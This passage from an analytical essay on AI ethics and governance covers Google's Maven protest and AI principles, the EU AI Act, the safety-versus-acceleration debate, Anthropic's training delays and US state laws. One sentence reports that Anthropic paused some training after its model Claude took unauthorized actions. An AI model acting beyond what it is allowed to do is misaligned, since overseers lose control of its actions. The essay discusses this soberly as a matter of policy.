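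With groups of about fifty, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Reading a code once is also different from working under it for years. Several studies in other fields have found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code. News seemed to matter more in this experiment. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would, though those 19 may already have cared more about ethics.

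*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops that Google held for about 1,000 employees between 2019 and 2025. The workshops usually lasted one or two days. Facilitators wrote a story about the future effects of the team's product, and participants played users, regulators or people who might abuse it. They discussed which values were at stake, then committed to specific steps, such as an investigation or a design change.

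Lange and colleagues list 24 ways the workshops could fail. Some engineers passed responsibility to managers or lawyers, and others asked whether the facilitators were going to block them. One senior manager used the ethical questions to justify decisions already made, although junior engineers were challenging his points by the afternoon. Teams kept paying attention to their commitments when they wrote them into their normal planning documents. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect.

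Nobody formally measured the results or checked systematically whether teams kept their commitments. The teams had volunteered, and all seven researchers work or have worked at Google. The researchers admit that facilitators who win engineers' trust by endorsing a product's existing goals may end up providing "legitimization". Like Fisher's conversations in the nanotechnology laboratory, a workshop may improve a team's choices, but the team seldom decides what the company will sell or to whom.

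Academic research shows no obvious shift either. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used software to classify 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Only 12% had a main question about a social or ethical issue, and the proportion of such content rose and fell without a clear trend. Some leading conferences began asking for statements about a paper's effects on society, but earlier studies cited by Markus and colleagues found that researchers often skipped them or wrote the minimum.

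### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the Maven contract in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The petition also asked for a policy renouncing such work, according to the Associated Press (2018). Bloomberg, citing "people familiar with the meeting", reported that the head of Google's cloud business told staff on 1 June that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (*Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Other contractors,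 including Palantir, continued working on Maven.

Google published its AI principles six days later, so they can't have ended its part in Maven. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that the company would not build, including weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

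The pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It is debatable whether that would have excluded Maven, since the software analysed images and did not fire weapons.

The principles gave the protesters the general rule they had asked for, which a single cancelled contract could not provide. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. In December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service, although Amazon was already selling such a product. These are the best examples of the principles affecting later decisions, though fear of another revolt could have led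 to the same decisions.

### Outside boards

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members and said the council would meet four times that year. According to Time, hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

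The council would have had no power to stop a product, so its loss may have changed little. But a board without formal power can still influence a company if its members are willing to embarrass it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the board had opposed even a small trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The limit on facial recognition lasted about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras equipped with it.

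### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's pledge lasted slightly longer, until February 2025, when the company removed its promises on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the new version, Google executives cited global competition and said that democracies should lead in AI. They replaced the old list with three broad aims and did not mention removing the pledge. The Office of Senator Markey complained to the company that the new language was vague.

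In 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that about 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. This time management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow these limits. One added that Google must remove technical safeguards that get in the way of lawful government use.

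Employees had lost much of their bargaining power since 2018. Technology companies had laid off staff and hoped that AI could replace some engineers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Other large companies had accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them, lost its military business, and had to go to court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

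The remaining critics could quote the principles, but executives could interpret them as they liked. Alex Turner, a scientist who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, later left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) says in its latest report on responsible AI that the principles still guide its work.

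Some employees have since turned to other methods. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covers Sofia Liguori's resignation in October. On 12 November, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind for a binding ballot on unionisation. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

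Google's principles therefore count as steering, but only within one company and for a few years. The protest had won a concession on one contract, and the principles extended it to a class of contracts. But they depended on the same pressure from employees, and Google could drop them once that pressure weakened.

### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company publishes ethical commitments to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, made this criticism in his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He suggested ways to recognise a serious commitment, including independent oversight and a stable list of standards, neither of which Google had.

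The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge from inside the EU expert group. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and people from industry far outnumbered them. Metzinger had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members objected to the term, and the guidelines published in April 2019 listed only "critical concerns". He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

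There is strong evidence that voluntary principles bind companies only weakly. It is harder to show that these principles prevented legislation. Congress passed no general AI law in these years, but it had not passed a general privacy law either, so company principles were probably not the main obstacle.

Defenders reply that voluntary principles can prepare the way for law by giving legislators concepts and wording that many people already accept. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for a Council of Europe committee that was considering a binding agreement on AI, treated such principles as "soft law". The EU is the best place to test this claim because its guidelines and its law are both public.

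### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said it had derived the minimum requirements from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan.

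| Expert group's requirement, 2019 | What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to oversee the system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training data, with privacy mostly left to existing law |
| Transparency | Automatic logs and clear instructions for users |
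| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, and some assessments of effects on people's rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Risk management, documentation and fines |

Five of the seven requirements have fairly direct counterparts in the EU's AI Act. The fairness requirement became narrower, and the one on society and the environment stayed largely voluntary. The Act restored one of Metzinger's red lines by banning social scoring, but not the other, because it exempts military uses altogether. An EU company would therefore not violate the Act by building the kind of system that Google's staff protested against.

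This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most ethics principles, because the Commission named the guidelines as its source. But the EU would probably have regulated AI without them. It already had strong laws on data protection and product safety, and Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019 before taking office as Commission president. The guidelines more likely affected what the law requires than whether it was passed. The expert group had less influence on the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as Gemini, because legislators added them later, as these models improved.

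The law has also taken a long time to apply. It entered into force in August 2024, its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. On that timetable, most of the expert group's requirements would become binding more than eight years after it published them.

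Britain chose not to give its five AI principles legal force and let existing regulators apply them. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. They heard that some council employees were secretly putting confidential case notes into public chatbots, against national guidance. Councils already had legal duties to protect such data, so a binding AI law might not have stopped this. The interviewees also wanted training, and more influence over the few companies that supply councils with software.

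## 2023–2026: the middle ground between AI safety and acceleration

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the public argument soon turned from how companies should behave to how fast they should develop AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 AI principles, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in a manifesto that any slowdown in AI would cause deaths.

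### The two camps

People in the safety camp expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, perhaps within a few years. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would do what its makers want. Engineers can fix a faulty chatbot, but they may not be able to fix a system that can outwit them. The safety camp therefore wants to slow development until researchers solve this problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

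People in the acceleration camp expect AI to cure diseases and make almost everyone richer, so they think delay also harms people. They doubt that officials can judge the risks of machines that don't exist yet, and they fear that a country that slows down will fall behind China. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a call for slower development at a San Francisco conference. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, answered, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

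Sceptics of a slowdown also point to warnings that have not come true. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) noted that three years after the open letter, humanity still existed and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but a weaker one to people who worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

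Many people belong to neither the AI safety camp nor the acceleration camp. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides.

### Speed and values

People who place themselves in the middle are often answering different questions, such as how fast companies should make AI more capable, or what AI is for and who should be in charge once it can outperform people. Someone can be moderate about the pace of development and radical about AI's purpose and who should be in charge, or the reverse.

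The Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris had co-founded to reform social media, turned to AI in 2023. Harris describes a "narrow path" between two bad futures, one in which everybody has powerful AI and nobody controls it, and one in which a few companies or governments control all of it. Harris, the Center's best-known member, also signed the 2023 letter, so he has at times sided with the safety camp on how fast AI should develop.

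The technology entrepreneur Brendan McCord launched the Cosmos Institute in 2024. The institute worries that people will let machines do their thinking, and it gives grants to what it calls philosopher-builders, engineers who write software meant to strengthen users' reasoning. Its method resembles that of Schumacher's group, which built prototypes to show that another kind of machine was possible. Like that group, it has to get many people to use what it funds. The writer Jason Crawford holds a related view, which he calls techno-humanism. He thinks technology is good because it serves human life and choice, and he wants more of it, including more work on safety. Neither McCord nor Crawford is mainly asking companies to slow down.

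Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in 2023. He wants engineers to speed up work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. In 2025 he added that governments might also need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency, which would be a much stricter measure than most moderates want.

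Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject much of the argument about superintelligence. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well. They expect slow adoption to give people time to stay in control, and would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who can build AI. The essay is mainly about how slowly organisations outside the laboratory change, so rapid progress inside it does not refute their view. AI companies are harder for the argument to account for, because they can put a new model to work at once. Anthropic said its model Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

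In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He meant systems that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, and that stay within limits people set. But Microsoft would set most of those limits itself, so outsiders would have trouble telling these systems from any other powerful product.

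AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, objects to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence draws too much attention away from questions about who is responsible for AI.

| Who | How fast? | What should AI serve, and who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Pause research soon and delay superintelligence for years | Nobody builds dangerous AI before researchers know how to make it safe |
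| Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence | Families, workers and the common good, with people in charge |
| Anthropic | Slow down at the riskiest stage, without a general pause | Democratic government, though AI may do many tasks alone |
| Defensive acceleration | Fast for defence, slow for the most dangerous systems | Many people, with power spread widely |
| OpenAI | Keep building, with limits that can rise | People who keep control of their future |
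| AI as normal technology | No special brake | Existing institutions, made more resilient |
| Cosmos Institute | No general call to slow down | People who reason for themselves |
| Techno-humanism | Faster | Human life and choice |

The right-hand column contains much more agreement than the middle one. Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI says it should serve people, so knowing that a group is humanist doesn't help much in predicting what it would want a company to do next month.

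### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026, the widest humanist coalition so far published a declaration, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Members wrote it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles fall under five themes, from keeping humans in charge to holding AI companies accountable. Its backers include the actors' union, evangelical leaders and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Harris signed it, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

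Some of the coalition's principles are specific demands that companies label bots, that lawmakers deny AI systems legal personhood, and that AI executives face criminal liability for certain egregious harms. In the institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not use emotional attachment to exploit children. Few people would disagree with either statement, and neither includes a trade-off. The announcement gives no polling figure for criminal liability, which would have been a better test of public support.

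The Future of Life Institute is an odd convener for a moderate coalition. It is moderate about most present uses of AI and wants people to have useful tools that they control. But besides the 2023 letter, it has organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, which Bannon and Rice also signed.

Britain's 14-day rule also permitted embryo research up to an absolute limit, but scientists gave up nothing by accepting that limit at the time. Several AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and a ban would end their main project, so they have much more reason to resist than the embryologists did.

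The institute has also begun an advertising campaign in five states and will spend up to $8 million on it. Nobody has yet traced a change in an AI product to the declaration. But the declaration is less than a year old, and the people who wrote it may care more about elections and laws than about products.

### Six weeks or three days

The clearest recent change in pace came from Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for a federal law and described what the company was already doing. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous stage safely.

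Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

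The AI Futures Project reached a very different estimate. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Both numbers can be right because Amodei was counting the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland was estimating how much that delay postponed the day when some AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, and its scientists could keep testing better training methods with help from the Claude models they already had. If a company postpones this winter's model and plans a stronger one for the summer, the summer model may still be almost on time, because it depends mostly on research and chips that kept arriving during the delay. If the summer model is the first dangerous one, delaying the winter model will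 have postponed the danger very little.

Anthropic made a second promise that may matter more if it lasts. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that a law could require 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Lifland estimated what would happen if companies waited every time:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
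|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits add up because they recur with each new AI model, but during each wait researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their model separately for a 14-day wait and found that it would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

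These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and Gould and Bostock used the same underlying model, so their result isn't independent support. The AI Futures Project wants a full pause in AI research, which gives it a reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Still, it praised Anthropic's waiting periods and found that they would have a real effect.

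Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it doesn't delay dangerous AI. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them.

The delay followed smaller pauses that summer. OpenAI stopped some work in August after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic later disclosed that it had also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

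Humanist groups deserve little credit for these pauses. The companies justified them with arguments from the safety camp and were reacting to what their own models could do. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, credits elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic with an important part in reshaping their companies. Money may also have mattered. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A reputation for caution could attract investors, although investors would not normally welcome a delayed product.

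### What the state laws compel

A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, but three American states have imposed duties that companies cannot drop so easily. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describe the main duties for large developers.

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
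| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The safety camp supplied much of the pressure for these laws, and moderates did much to shape them. In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener, with support from groups concerned about catastrophic risk, got a stricter bill through the legislature. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made it easier to sue them over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended openness about safety, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener based SB 53 largely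 on those recommendations, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in 2025. In New York, legislators passed the RAISE Act, and the governor then negotiated a weaker version with lower fines and text closer to California's.

None of the three laws stops a company from training or releasing a powerful model. Most of the leading developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so the laws changed less than the list of duties suggests. But California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, and a company that rewrites its framework has to publish its reasons. Google could abandon its pledge on weapons without being fined or having to explain why.

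The penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a millionth of the valuation that Anthropic was reportedly seeking. The Illinois audits may be more useful, because an outside auditor can find problems that a company has missed or does not want to disclose.

The acceleration camp tried to stop state AI laws before most of them passed. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. The dispute is now over whether a federal law should replace the state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should remain free to go further in most areas.

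### Chatbots as companions

Humanists have had more direct influence on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and the Center for Humane Technology provided expert help with the case. Garcia then supported a bill by California state senator Steve Padilla.

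The resulting law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide. If an operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's earlier law also requires reminders and a suicide procedure.

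The suicide procedures in SB 243 may save lives, but its reminders are the kind of measure that did little on social media. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support for the bill because they thought late amendments had weakened it too much. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stronger bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the operator could show the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

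Character.AI went further than the law in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was facing several lawsuits, questions from regulators and a proposed federal ban, and it probably would not have given up so many young users without that pressure. This was a substantive change for many people, although teenagers could still talk to a general chatbot or lie about their age. Parents and their lawyers did the most to bring it about. The Center contributed by arguing, as it had about social media, that the product's design caused the harm.

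### Company heads speak up for human control

By late 2026, AI executives were using humanist language against one another. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to letting a car drive itself once evidence shows it drives more safely than people. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that people should have agency over the future.

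Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he called letting AI govern people a terrible idea, but had mixed views on letting it finish a task by itself, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.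 The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

His distinction is reasonable, but it blurs in practice. An AI system that decides which patients get a scarce drug is both completing a task and governing people.

The rivals had their own reasons to speak up. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a growing public backlash. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that the investor Bill Gurley helped spread the term "handoverism" on 16 November, days before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The timing makes the sudden agreement among executives less impressive, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

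On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, credited to Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. It gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. It proposes evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each major step. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman explaining that the limits can rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

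Downes is probably too harsh, since a limit that moves can still hold a company back for a while. How well it does so depends on who can move it. If OpenAI judges its own safeguards, it can raise the limit whenever a rival gets ahead. The Pro-Human coalition wanted courts and legislatures to control such limits. Brockman has also given millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

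So far, the coalition seems to have been co-opted by the executives more than it has steered them. They have taken up its most popular principle, which requires them to give up nothing, and have said little about the principles that would require sacrifices. That could change if they accept limits that someone else can enforce. Facebook adopted "time well spent" in 2018 but did not accept such limits until courts and states forced some on it.

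### Should humanists lead?

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who says he speaks for himself, also warns about a handover to machines. He says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will run society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry share this view because they believe the outcome is inevitable, not because they believe it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said he did not want a superintelligence to rule, but could see no other outcome and feared extinction more.

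Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to give the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. After Amodei's denial, Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements still point towards a handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. If Ball is right, some of those people may be resigned to a handover rather than in favour of it, so the figure is hard to interpret.

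Williams has a point about independence, since the stricter rules on social media came mostly from people the companies did not employ. But those outsiders relied on insiders' documents, and a humanist movement with no allies inside AI companies would struggle to learn what an unreleased model can do.

A middle-ground movement would also have to decide what it wants. Cosmos, the unions and the Future of Life Institute could agree that people should govern themselves but disagree about whether to ban superintelligence. Williams's title refers to stopping the industry, a demand about speed that many humanists would reject.

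### AI beside the earlier technologies

AI is moving much faster than the technologies that earlier reformers dealt with. Denmark had about ten years to try out wind turbines before it ruled out nuclear power, and Britain took six years to turn the Warnock report into law. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Even if that happens five years later than they expect, a process as slow as Warnock's would still finish too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

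Speed also makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because companies may build the next model on top of the last one before anyone has evidence of harm.

Ownership of AI is more concentrated than in most of the earlier cases. In Denmark, a carpenter could build a wind turbine and connect it to the grid, but most citizens can't take that route with AI because nobody can train a leading model at home. Concentration also means that a law, or an agreement among a handful of companies, could cover most of the leading systems, much as a few supermarket chains decided whether Europeans ate GM food. But such an agreement would be vulnerable to Chinese competition. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most in usual circumstances, so a long pause in the United States alone would probably use it up.

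Reformers can work through state legislatures and courts, and they can win over researchers whom the companies badly want to keep. Google's staff lost much of their bargaining power between 2018 and 2026, while a small number of top AI scientists seem to have gained some. That gain may not last, because resignations do less harm to a company whose models can do its research. Outsiders may gain access if companies accept Amodei's proposal to embed independent expert evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Private investors pay for the leading models, so there is still no equivalent of the research council that held back the money for the SPICE balloon.

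The moderates' biggest problem may be that they have no obvious alternative to offer. European supermarkets could buy ordinary soya, and Danes could buy wind turbines. A hospital can sometimes choose a specialised program for diagnosis, but most customers prefer general models because they can do so many jobs. The inventions Buterin wants, such as better vaccines, would protect people from dangerous AI without replacing it. For now, most middle positions offer different limits on the same models rather than a different technology.

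### For and against a middle position

Moderates can argue that the danger depends on decisions people have not yet made. Amodei objects to treating AI as if it had a fixed chance of causing disaster, because careful training, good security and a willingness to hold a model back all change the odds. A movement that accepts AI can ask for these things without waiting for a treaty with China. It can also bring together people who agree on little else, as the Pro-Human coalition did. Under this approach, patients would still get new drugs, and if the safety camp turns out to be wrong about superintelligence, moderates will have given up relatively little.

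The safety camp answers that a partial precaution may not reduce the risk proportionally. A two-month delay helps only if researchers can finish the necessary work in that time. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which no American company or state can provide alone. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic speeds up the AI race by trying to lead it, and thinks even the "top" of its "race to the top" is woefully inadequate. On this view, moderate reforms could do harm by persuading voters that someone is dealing with the problem.

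Accelerationists think the middle position does more harm than it seems to. They argue that reporting duties tend to grow and that only large companies can afford the lawyers. The state laws partly address this objection by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Accelerationists also object that people would die if a cure were delayed by even a few months, which the laws do not address.

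How much a moderate pace can achieve therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and experts' estimates of how long that will take differ by years. The humanist demands about children, labels and liability for harm depend much less on that difficulty, because a companion chatbot can hurt a teenager whether superintelligence arrives in 2027, in 2040 or never.
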